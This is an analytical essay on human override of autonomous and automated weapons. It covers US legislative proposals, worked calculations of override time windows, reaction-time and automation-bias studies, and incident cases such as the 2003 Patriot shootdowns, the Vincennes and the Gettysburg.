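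The proposal matters here because an operator who watches only the weapon may miss a mistake made much earlier. According to NOTUS, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school during the 2026 war with Iran after labelling it a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. A weapon flying to a wrongly labelled building is working normally, so its operator would have no reason to stop it without independent information about the building. Clark worries that it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its decision, whereas in conventional planning many specialists check one another's work. The House proposal calls for guidelines on such software but does not itself give anyone a veto.

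The Senate Armed Services Committee went further towards protecting the override. Its draft of the same bill, finished on 10 June, would require supervision by human operators and "methods for intervention or termination", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also require a fail-safe way to take manual control, adequate monitoring data for the people in charge, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. A military that met these conditions would combine live supervision with status watching and later review. However, a switch that can prevent the next attack but not stop the one under way could arguably satisfy the requirement for "intervention or termination".

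Most of this language came from two senior Democrats, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the main text. The same committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, so these senators wanted more autonomy and more human override. A committee draft is weaker evidence than a law, but it counts against the idea that Washington as a whole has settled for monitoring.

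### Weapons that could act alone but wait for consent

Some weapons can already attack on their own, and only policy prevents this. Just Security puts Anduril's Altius drones in this group. A change of settings and orders may be enough to remove human control from such a drone, without rebuilding it.

That makes it hard to judge a weapon from its specifications. The Turkish company STM says a human operator fully performs its Kargu-2 drone's precision strikes. But a 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the drone's possible use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters, with no data connection between operator and munition. Some analysts concluded it had been fully autonomous there, which STM disputes. The operator consented to the attack if STM is right, but could not even monitor it as it happened if the analysts are right.

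In July 2026, the US Marines chose Bullfrog, a gun turret that uses cameras and software to aim a machine gun at small drones. Its American maker, Allen Control Systems, has said that the turret is technically able to fire by itself but leaves the decision to an operator. Used that way, it is a consent weapon, so the Marines' choice is not evidence of a move to monitoring. If the Marines let it fire automatically, its place on the scale would depend on whether the operator could see which drone the gun had picked and stop the burst in time.

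Robotic wingmen are a clearer case of designers keeping human consent. The US Air Force is developing these uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly alongside crewed fighters. They are probably the closest yet to what the 2009 planners imagined. Air Force leaders have said that software will do much of the flying but that a person will decide whether to use weapons.

A pilot might make that decision by approving each missile just before launch, or by picking out a group of enemy aircraft and leaving the wingman to attack them. Both can count as semi-autonomous under the directive, but a pilot who approves a group may need an override later if the situation changes, so keeping consent does not always make the override redundant.

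### Removal by design and loss in use

If a new version of a weapon dropped the override that an earlier version had, that would be good evidence that designers are moving away from the override. Weapons that never had one are not evidence of this. The US Navy's Captor, a mine that entered service around 1979, waited on a mooring in deep water and released a homing torpedo when it detected a submarine. No operator watched it or could call the torpedo back. Israel's Harpy was hunting radars on its own by the early 1990s. The Harop, a later drone from the same maker, sends video to an operator who can call off an attack, so that family of weapons gained an override as the technology improved.

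In most of the known American cases, a weapon gained an autonomous mode but kept human consent or an override. The closest cases to removing the override by design are foreign. Russia's V2U can reportedly complete an attack without any operator. Wondrasek repeats an unconfirmed account from Ukraine in which a small swarm cut its own communications in mid-2024 and then chose and struck targets. Cutting the link on purpose would remove the override, though only for that mission. Ukraine denies fielding such systems.

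It is much easier to find overrides that still exist but that nobody can use. Jamming can block the stop command, or the attack may be over before the operator understands it. One person may also have too many weapons to watch. Anduril advertises "teams of low-cost autonomous systems under the command of a single human operator". If each of twenty drones has its own abort button, that operator may have enough attention to use only one or two of them.

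Consent can become less meaningful in a similar way. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a US Army exercise in which 20 people using Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's AI targeting software, did work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003, so each person was responsible for about a hundred times as much of the output. At a hearing in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

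Whether an override is removed by design or becomes useless in practice affects who gets to decide. If a designer removes the override from a defensive gun, the gun also loses its exemption from senior review, so several officials should have to approve the change. If the override becomes useless because attacks get faster or the operator has more guns to watch, the weapon may keep its "operator-supervised" label and its exemption, and nobody has to make a decision. A military can sometimes restore such an override, though, with a better link or fewer weapons per operator, without redesigning the weapon.

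The public evidence that designers are abandoning the override is stronger for plans and vocabulary than for American weapons. But that evidence is very incomplete. Just Security found no reports that the US military fields fully autonomous offensive weapons, and no direct official statement that it does not. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023) that the department could not comment on the directive's review process for any particular weapon. The public might therefore not know if senior officials had approved a weapon without an override.

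## How much time an operator has to stop an engagement

Whether an operator can stop an engagement in time depends on how the override window compares with the human response time. For a weapon that shoots at something flying towards it, the longest possible window follows from two distances and a speed:

override window ≤ (detection range − last useful firing range) ÷ closing speed − processing time

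Detection range is the distance at which the weapon's sensors first pick up an object. The last useful firing range is how close the object can come before a shot would be too late to protect the ship. Closing speed is how fast the distance between the object and the ship shrinks, and processing time is how long the computer takes to track and classify the object and show it to the operator.

This is an upper limit because an automatic weapon may fire before the last useful moment, which leaves the operator less time to veto. Designers could make it wait longer, but then it would have fewer chances to shoot again after a miss.

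### A worked example

In an illustrative case, a ship detects a missile at 20 km and must fire on it by 2 km. The missile covers the 18 km in between in 60 seconds at 300 metres per second (a little below the speed of sound) and in 18 seconds at 1,000 metres per second. A gun with a weaker radar might detect the same missiles only at 5 km, which would leave 10 and 3 seconds respectively. Processing time would shorten all of these times.

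| Detected at | Must fire by | Closing speed | Window for one missile | Time per missile if eight arrive together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 2 km | 300 m/s | 60 s | 7.5 s |
| 20 km | 2 km | 1,000 m/s | 18 s | 2.3 s |
| 5 km | 2 km | 300 m/s | 10 s | 1.3 s |
| 5 km | 2 km | 1,000 m/s | 3 s | 0.4 s |

Additional attackers slow the computer much less than they slow the operator. In tests reported in *Data-Fusion-Based Algorithm for Assessing Threat Levels of Low-Altitude and Slow-Speed Small Targets*, software took about 13 milliseconds to assess the threat from eight targets and under 70 milliseconds for 200. These times cover only the calculation. The full process takes longer because a radar also has to follow an object long enough to establish its course.

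Dividing the window by eight is crude, because an operator might dismiss seven of the missiles at a glance and spend the whole window on the one that looks different, or stop all eight shots with a single hold-fire order. But a gun that can shoot at only one target at a time has to start early. If each engagement takes 2 seconds, the gun must begin the first of eight engagements 14 seconds before the latest moment it can begin the last. Against missiles that fly at 1,000 metres per second and come into view at 20 km, the operator then has 4 seconds to veto the first shot instead of 18.

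### Windows for real weapons

The curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile from a ship's radar until it is fairly close. A standard approximation for the radar horizon in kilometres is 4.12 × (√a + √m), where a is the antenna's height and m is the missile's height, both in metres. An antenna 20 metres up could detect a missile 5 metres above the waves at about 28 km. Reflections from the sea can delay detection further, so 20 km is a reasonable figure for the example.

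According to NavWeaps, the 1988 Phalanx ranks threats at about 9,100 metres and engages them at about 3,600. Cruise missiles held by the Houthis, the armed group that controls much of Yemen, probably fly at around 1,100 km/h, according to *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024). At that speed, a missile takes about 18 seconds to travel between those two ranges. At twice the speed of sound, it would take about 8. These times are upper limits on how long an operator has to stop the engagement, since the control panel may not show the target as soon as the computer ranks it.

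An operator who stops an engagement by mistake has very little time to reverse the decision. Tollast reports that the Phalanx on the destroyer USS Gravely shot down a Houthi missile about 1.6 km from the ship, roughly 5 seconds from impact. If an operator had stopped the gun because the missile looked like a friendly aircraft, they would have had only a few seconds to realise the error and let the gun fire.

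The Goalkeeper, a Dutch gun with a similar job, leaves less time against a faster missile. According to Seaforces Online's *Goalkeeper CIWS*, the gun reportedly takes 5.5 seconds from detecting a missile at twice the speed of sound to destroying it. The engagement starts when the missile is 1,500 metres away and ends at 300 metres. The missile covers those 1,200 metres in about 1.8 seconds, which leaves about 3.7 seconds between detection and the start of the engagement.

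The operator may have even less time than that. Flight times in NavWeaps' *30mm Goalkeeper* imply that a shell takes about 1.3 seconds to travel 1,500 metres. If "starts" means that the first shells reach the missile at that range, the gun must have fired 1.3 seconds earlier, and the operator has at most 2.4 seconds. The gun also uses part of that time to track the missile and aim.

Some weapons act too quickly for an operator to stop an engagement. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* gives the example of Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect vehicles by destroying incoming rocket-propelled grenades within milliseconds. The crew can decide whether to switch such a system on but cannot veto individual shots.

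Longer-range weapons give a ship's crew more time. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* describes supersonic missiles that cover half a mile to a mile every second, so they would cross the Phalanx gun's range of a couple of miles in 2 to 4 seconds. Crews therefore try to stop them further out with their own missiles.

An operator can use only a small part of the time between detection and impact to make a decision. In Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks*, a transcript of a *60 Minutes* report, the captain of the destroyer USS Mason says the crew can see a ballistic missile one to two minutes out. The captain has 9 to 15 seconds of that to decide what to do. Tracking the missile, predicting its path and flying an interceptor to it presumably take up most of the rest. The captain's decision is also harder than a veto because, according to CBS News' *U.S. Navy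 three-star admiral discusses the mission*, crews may have to choose which weapon to use as well as whether to fire.

All these windows are for real missiles, which an operator has no reason to spare. The veto matters when the system picks the wrong target, and many wrong targets are slower. A friendly helicopter flying at 70 metres per second (an illustrative speed) would take 79 seconds to cover the distance between the Phalanx's two ranges, and a friendly jet at 250 metres per second would take 22 seconds. An operator may therefore have time to save a helicopter even if they could never veto a shot at a supersonic missile. The jet is a harder case because it flies at close to the speed of a cruise missile, so the operator can learn little from its speed about what it is.

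### How quickly people respond

An operator's response might take 6 seconds: 1 second to notice that something is wrong, 3 to understand it, 1 to decide, half a second to press the control, and half a second for the link to carry the picture to the operator and the command back to the weapon. These numbers are illustrative too, but experiments give some idea of how realistic they are.

| Task | Sample | Mean time | Spread |
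|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button when a pattern appears | 1,469 adults | 0.23 s | Standard deviation 0.03 s |
| Choose between two buttons | 1,466 adults | 0.55 s | Standard deviation 0.07 s |
| Take over from an automated car (published studies) | 520 cases | 2.72 s | Study means from 0.69 to 19.79 s |
| Take over from an automated car (manufacturers' reports) | 1,143 cases | 1.14 s | Manufacturers' means from 0.83 to 3.10 s |

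The button-pressing times come from *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015), in which volunteers in a New Zealand town pressed a button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. Their times are close to the fastest a person can respond, because they had nothing to interpret and only one thing to do.

People took more than twice as long to respond when they had to choose between two buttons. In the companion experiment, *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015), volunteers pressed one button for a blue P and another for an orange P or an F of either colour. The letters came faster as people got them right, which kept up the pressure. People pressed the wrong button 6.5% of the time, and they were slower when a letter shared the target's colour or shape. Each person's times also varied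 a lot from trial to trial, with a standard deviation of 0.16 seconds.

A 3-second window is therefore long enough to press a stop button, even after making a simple choice. But a weapon's operator has to work out which choice is right, often with information from elsewhere, and neither experiment included a task like that.

Drivers taking over from an automated car are a closer comparison, because they have been supervising a machine and must understand a changing situation. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, measure takeover time from the car's request for help to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In one experiment they review, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. The manufacturers' times are shorter, perhaps because their drivers were trained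 testers who expected to intervene.

An average response time doesn't show the slow responses, which matter most when there is little time to act. A few drivers usually need much longer than the rest to take over. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites a study in which non-emergency takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

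The danger may also take time to start falling after an operator first responds. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 takeovers on real roads in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5% of them, the car came closer to a collision in the next five seconds than in the previous five, measured by the time to impact at current speeds. An abort can involve a similar lag because a drone still has to turn away after it receives the command, whereas a veto on a gun that has not yet fired takes effect almost at once.

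The experiment closest to a weapons crew's work simulated air defence on a Canadian frigate. In *Supporting dynamic change detection* (Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues, 2016), 51 students classified up to ten aircraft on a radar screen, fired at hostile ones and watched for aircraft that turned hostile. The students failed to act on about 13% of those changes within 15 seconds. A second group, which also had a running log of every change, missed about 15%, which was not significantly more. The students had not looked at most of the aircraft whose changes they missed, so much of the problem was failing to notice. If sailors behaved similarly, a 15-second window would be too short in roughly one case in seven.

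Supervising a more capable machine can slow people down. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 people did a simulated air traffic control task in which software missed 6 of 30 conflicts between aircraft. For half of them, the software resolved the other conflicts, while for the rest it only highlighted aircraft that might conflict. People took 12.1 seconds longer to fix a missed conflict when the software normally resolved them. A weapons crew would probably lose less than 12 seconds, because missile attacks develop faster than air traffic conflicts and put more pressure on people to act at once. But the result suggests that operators who are used to a gun handling everything will be slower to intervene than operators who regularly take part.

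It's unclear how far these results apply to trained crews. Sailors practise for this and know what an attack looks like, so they may be quicker than students or ordinary drivers. The captain of the USS Mason told *60 Minutes* that the crew was proficient enough to act within the 9 to 15 seconds. However, drivers usually get a clear request to take over, and braking is often the right response. An operator may get no warning that the computer has made a mistake, and stopping the engagement could get the ship hit.

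ARI also relies on driving studies, because there is little direct research. It estimates that people need at least about 3 seconds for even a basic grasp of the situation, with worthwhile gains up to about 7 seconds. It bases a proposed minimum decision time on these figures. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), an experiment with members of the public and the US Military Academy, gave participants 7 or 10 seconds to tell from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. These limits were meant to create pressure, so they don't show how long the task takes.

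An operator may respond too late even when the window is longer than their typical response time. Suppose an operator's response times follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 6 seconds and a sigma of 0.5, so that about two-thirds fall between 3.6 and 9.9 seconds and a few are much longer. Given the windows in the worked example, the operator would almost always respond in time with 60 seconds, about 99% of the time with 18 seconds, about 85% with 10 seconds, and about 8% with 3 seconds. If eight missiles share the 60-second window, the operator has 7.5 seconds for each and responds in time to about two-thirds of them.

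### What a late override still saves

An operator who is too late to stop the first shot may still prevent later ones. The number of engagements completed before the stop is roughly the response time divided by the time per engagement. Suppose a gun mistakes eight friendly drones for enemy ones and engages one every 2 seconds. If the operator takes 6 seconds to stop it, about three drones are lost and five survive. At 12 seconds only two survive, and at 16 seconds none do.

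The operator may respond faster once the gun starts firing, because the noise is hard to miss. If the crew was not expecting an attack, they know from the first mistaken shot that something is wrong. During a real attack, though, they cannot tell a mistaken shot from any other by its sound.

Stopping the gun is less attractive if most of the targets are real threats. Suppose only one of the eight is friendly, and it is equally likely to be anywhere in the gun's queue. A stop after three engagements saves it five times out of eight, but leaves at least four enemy drones unengaged. Vetoing only the friendly drone would avoid this, but the operator would have to know which one it was.

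With a single target, a late stop only shortens the burst. In 6 seconds a Phalanx would fire 450 rounds at its top rate, or 300 at the slower rate listed in the gunmaker's brochure, *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*. Either number of rounds is probably enough to destroy a helicopter. Stopping the gun at that point would save ammunition and might protect something behind the target.

### When there is more time

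Some weapons give an operator much more time. If a loitering munition circles for half an hour in search of enemy radar trucks (again an illustrative figure), the operator has up to that long to notice that it is over the wrong area, or that the orders have changed, and call it back.

The operator has less time to stop an attack on a particular truck, because that time starts only when the drone shows the truck to the operator. If the drone picks out a truck from 2 km away, flies towards it at 40 metres per second and can break off until it is 200 metres away, the operator has 45 seconds. A link delay of one second in each direction would reduce this to 43 seconds.

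Designers can give an operator more time to stop a drone much more easily than they can for a ship's gun. A missile will hit the ship if the gun waits too long, but a parked truck usually poses no such immediate danger. The drone could show the operator its target and circle for another minute before attacking, though the truck might drive off. The case for a fast, automatic attack is stronger if the truck is about to launch a missile.

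Supervising several drones uses up the extra time. An operator with twenty drones in the air for half an hour has an average of 90 seconds for each, but if four of them pick out targets at the same moment, the operator has only about 11 seconds per target before all four attacks can no longer be stopped.

Ships also face attacks that last for hours. Task & Purpose reports that the destroyer USS Carney once dealt with twelve attack drones and two cruise missiles over 10 hours, an average of one every 43 minutes, though they may have come in clusters. On the same deployment, the crew had seconds to detect a ballistic missile and decide how to engage it.

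A crew can sometimes make part of the decision before the override window opens. In the *60 Minutes* report, a rear admiral describes detecting Houthi reconnaissance drones and facing a missile attack 5 or 10 minutes later. The admiral concluded, as quoted by Rev, that the Houthis were using the drones to improve their targeting. Five minutes is enough time to locate the ship's own helicopters and give a hold-fire order that covers them.

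## How well people use the power to override

An operator who has enough time may still let a mistaken attack go ahead. To stop it, the operator must notice that something is wrong, judge that the weapon should not fire, and act. Long, uneventful watches make problems harder to notice, and operators who trust the computer or see only its data often fail to recognize that the weapon should not fire.

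### Long watches and lost practice

During the Second World War, British radar operators on anti-submarine patrol were missing contacts late in their watches, which led the psychologist Norman Mackworth to run the classic experiment on fading attention. He had servicemen spend two hours watching a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small steps. Twelve times in each half-hour the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and the watcher had to press a key. *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) reports that the men missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and 26 to 28% in each later half-hour.

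Mackworth's dial was duller than a ship's combat centre, where people talk and the picture changes. But his watchers had something to find every two or three minutes on average, while the supervisor of a reliable gun may go months without seeing it pick a wrong target. Shorter watches should help with the decline in vigilance over time, but they don't address the rarity of mistakes.

After US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the general in charge of the Army's air defence school asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who led the research that followed, thinks it is unrealistic to expect them to. In a study of weapon interfaces, Ioana Puscas of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, also calls the expectation unreasonable.

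An operator who notices a problem must then work out what is going on. Someone who has been making the decisions already knows which aircraft are nearby, what they are doing and where they will probably go next, but someone who has only been watching may have to find this out during the emergency. This is probably part of why people in the air traffic experiment by Griffiths and colleagues took 12 seconds longer to fix a missed conflict when the software usually resolved conflicts for them.

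Operators can also lose their skills over months and years. Hawley argues that automation often increases the need for training, because an operator has to understand both the battle and the computer's rules. After the 1991 Gulf War, however, the Army cut training for Patriot and used less experienced crews. Its own board of inquiry later criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. Hawley argues that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

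After the shootdowns, the Army added similar incidents to its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley reported in 2017 that crews still made the same kinds of mistakes in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events didn't follow the script. Hawley is hardly a neutral judge of the Army's response, because he had warned it about these problems since 1992, but the test results are harder to dismiss.

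### Trust in the computer's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine proposes and overlook evidence against it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested for it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), in which 80 students did a simulated flying task using instruments that were always right. Some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it.

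Either mistake can prevent a needed override. A weapon that misidentifies a helicopter will not usually warn the operator, who has to notice the error and then trust other evidence over the computer's label.

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. After each answer, most participants received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, which was right or wrong at random. They could then change their answer, and did so 23% of the time.

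How readily people followed the AI depended on how much they knew about AI. Those with the least knowledge and experience changed their answers about 20% of the time after getting advice from the AI. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate amount and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it.

Changing an answer isn't necessarily a sign of bias, though, because someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. In the practice rounds, participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of 5, barely better than the 2.5 they would get by guessing.

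Military participants did better on the task than civilians. *What is Human in Judgment* compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy, who did the same exercise in May 2025, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, and the civilians got 52%. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the answer against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer suggested by the AI in 3.9% of rounds and civilians in 9.0%.

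Those percentages include rounds in which the AI's advice was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for practice scores and knowledge of AI. Military training may explain the gap, but so may the kind of person who becomes a cadet, or the fact that the civilians took part three years earlier.

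An operator on the loop would probably do worse than 8%. The cadets committed to an answer before they heard from the AI, while an operator usually sees the computer's classification first. The experiment also prompted the cadets to reconsider every time, so it could not measure how often people miss an error that nobody points out. The AI's advice was wrong about half the time. According to a 2016 review cited in the cadet study, people make more of these errors with a machine that is consistently accurate, as a good weapon would be, than with one whose accuracy varies.

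People sometimes overrule a machine correctly. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning computer reported American missile launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, treated the report as a false alarm. He did so partly because a real first strike would involve far more missiles than the handful on the screen, and the computer did not have this knowledge about the enemy.

### Consent compared with veto

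If operators tend to accept the computer's proposals, it should matter whether accepting them takes an action. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper tested this in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (2002), with 12 people who each supervised one, two or four simulated drones searching for targets. At different times they controlled the drones by hand, had to approve the software's proposals before it acted, or let the software go ahead unless they objected. For some participants, 5% of the proposals were wrong. Performance was clearly better when the software needed approval than under either of the other arrangements.

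This is probably because operators have to notice a proposal to approve it, while operators with a veto can miss one by doing nothing. But twelve people is a small sample, and the advantage of requiring approval may shrink as approving becomes a habit.

Two American cases from 2026 show how weak human approval can be. Neither involved an override, because no weapon was choosing its own targets. In the first, an analyst used AI to prepare an intelligence report and misidentified the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East as parts for a nuclear weapons programme, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The report circulated in the US military during the war with Iran. The account rests on four anonymous sources, who said that American forces were preparing to intercept the ship (*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US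 to board China ship*, The Straits Times, 2026).

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, recounts a case in which military planes were already in the air when someone found an error. Keating considers it a textbook case of automation bias. That may be right, but it isn't publicly known how the analyst involved used the AI or how the error was found. The case does show that a false report can gain credibility as it passes through several people, since each may assume that someone earlier checked it.

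The second case is the mistaken strike on the girls' school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and others who blame people for the mistake. If they are right, the false information did not come from AI. Anyone who checked that database before approving the strike would have found the same outdated label, however carefully they looked.

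The evidence from Israel's war in Gaza is more disputed. Keating cites reporting by *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for targets from an AI system called Lavender, which was wrong as much as 10% of the time. *What is Human in Judgment* says early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and attributes the system's use to the level of confidence that commanders chose to accept. On that account, the operators were following a policy that tolerated errors, and closer attention would not have fixed it.

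### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) flying straight at the battery. The battery's crew fired, and both men in the Tornado died. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

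Whether consent or an override failed depends on the battery's firing mode. The ministry says the battery was operating "autonomously", by which it meant without direct contact with its headquarters, not that it was firing automatically. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and FlightGlobal (2004) also links the autonomous operation to the missing equipment. The ministry does not name the firing mode, but it reports that the crew launched the missile and had about a minute to decide whether to engage, which describes consent.

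The Tornado shootdown was most likely a failure of consent. Hawley instead traces both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode, but he is writing there about Patriot units in general, whereas the inquiry examined this particular crew.

A minute is much longer than most response times measured in experiments, so lack of time was probably not the crew's main problem. The Army had trained them "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

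The crew also had almost nothing to check the computer against. They sent the aircraft an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. This must have looked like confirmation, but the computer already counted it as a sign of a hostile missile, so the crew was using the same evidence twice. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without warning the aircrew. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted query, and its crew could not see the wider air picture because they had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery.

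The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were too loose. The Army had based them on many such missiles from around the world instead of the ones Iraq was known to have, and a Tornado coming in to land met the criteria. A crew trained to recognise false alarms might have caught the mistake, but this crew's training had concentrated on generic threats.

The override clearly failed in the second shootdown, of a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. Radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Hawley, the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the system fired when a misjudged order brought the launchers to ready.

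The interceptor's own seeker searched for the missile, found none and locked on to the F/A-18. The pilot was killed. Two overrides had failed by then, because that order had lifted the launcher standby and nobody had used the abort. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft. They thought they were shooting at a missile, so they had no reason to look for a mistake.

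### When the crew makes the mistake

People can also make mistakes when the machine's data are right. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter descending to attack. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial air route and transmitting a civilian code.

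The captain authorised the shot, so this too was a failure of consent. Later writers disagree about the cause. *What is Human in Judgment* says that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected a correct identification by Aegis. Puscas blames a confusing display and too much trust in the system.

Too much trust in the system does not fit the recorded data well, because a crew that relied on the altitude readings would have seen the airliner climbing. The criticism of the display has more merit, because the large screens did not show altitude and someone had to read the numbers on a small display and compare them over time. Aegis also gave no single, clear identification of the aircraft. An operator picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft at the airport the airliner had just left, which supported the belief that it was an F-14. Fogarty's investigation concluded that stress and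 an unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major role.

The case makes it hard to see the operator purely as a safeguard against the machine. A crew that can mistake a climbing airliner for a diving fighter could presumably make the opposite mistake and stop a shot that would have saved the ship.

In December 2024 another American cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired at two friendly F/A-18s during a Houthi attack in the Red Sea. The ship had identified the first one as an anti-ship missile, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the Navy's investigators called the decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent". They wrote that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that the combat centre's team could not help him regain it.

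The captain's consent was the first check to fail, but the next few minutes are better evidence about overrides. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the ship fired two missiles within about a minute. One hit its target, and the other passed a plane length or two behind the second jet. In the same minute, a legal officer in the strike group noticed that the display marked the supposed missile as friendly. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us."

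According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, the battle watch captain could have ordered the ship to hold fire or break off but didn't for almost five minutes. Someone else had correctly identified the error. The delay probably made no difference to the first jet. The second missile was already in the air or about to be, so only a very fast order could have affected it. The ship was also tracking a third friendly jet as a possible threat, and a hold-fire order would have protected it.

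### The cost of stopping the wrong shot

An override can also stop an attack that should have gone ahead. In May 1987, two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx was on standby and never fired. Nobody had vetoed a shot, but a mistaken veto could have the same result.

Patriot units had shot down friendly aircraft, and after the loss of the F/A-18 the Air Force barred the units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a unit to get permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

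There is little good evidence on how often operators would stop a correct shot. The figures that seem most relevant are in *What is Human in Judgment*, where cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%, but these are probably much too high for this purpose. The cadets' percentage is based on 516 rounds, which is close to the number of easier rounds in which they would have received AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524). It therefore seems to count cadets as rejecting advice when the AI agreed with their first answer and they kept it.

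Suppose, for illustration, that an operator has a 70% chance of noticing a mistaken engagement, an 80% chance of then judging it correctly, and a 50% chance of then acting in time. The override would catch 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 28% of mistakes. Suppose also that 1% of engagements are mistaken and that operators wrongly stop 2% of correct ones. In 10,000 engagements, the override would then stop 28 of the 100 mistaken ones and 198 of the 9,900 correct ones.

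In 10,000 engagements, 100 are mistaken and 9,900 are correct. The operators prevent 28 wrongful attacks and stop 198 shots at real threats. Since 198 ÷ 28 is about 7.1, the override does more good than harm only if a wrongful attack is at least about seven times as bad as a missed threat. In general:

break-even ratio = (share of engagements that are correct × share of those wrongly stopped) ÷ (share that are mistaken × share of those caught)

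| Assumption changed | Mistakes caught | How many times worse a wrongful attack must be |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 7.1 |
| Operator acts in time 90% of the time | 50% | 3.9 |
| Operator acts in time 10% of the time | 5.6% | 35 |
| Operator judges correctly 10% of the time | 3.5% | 57 |
| Operators wrongly stop 0.5% of correct shots | 28% | 1.8 |
| 0.1% of engagements are mistaken | 28% | 71 |
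| 5% of engagements are mistaken | 28% | 1.4 |

Measured by deaths, shooting down Flight 655 was 7.8 times as bad as the attack on the Stark, just enough to justify the override under the original assumptions. Mistakenly shooting down a two-seat jet would fall far short of that ratio. But a missile can also sink a ship with hundreds of people aboard, or do no harm because another defence stops it. If only a quarter of the wrongly stopped shots led to a missile hit, a wrongful attack would need to be only about 1.8 times as bad as a hit to justify the override.

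The fourth row describes the situation of the crew that fired on the Tornado. An operator who sees only the computer's data will tend to be wrong whenever the computer is, so more time to override adds little. A camera or a reliable link to other units could help much more.

A more accurate weapon also makes the override harder to justify. If errors fall from 1% of engagements to 0.1%, operators have a tenth as many to catch but still stop about as many good shots. They might also catch a smaller share of the errors, since people check a reliable machine less.

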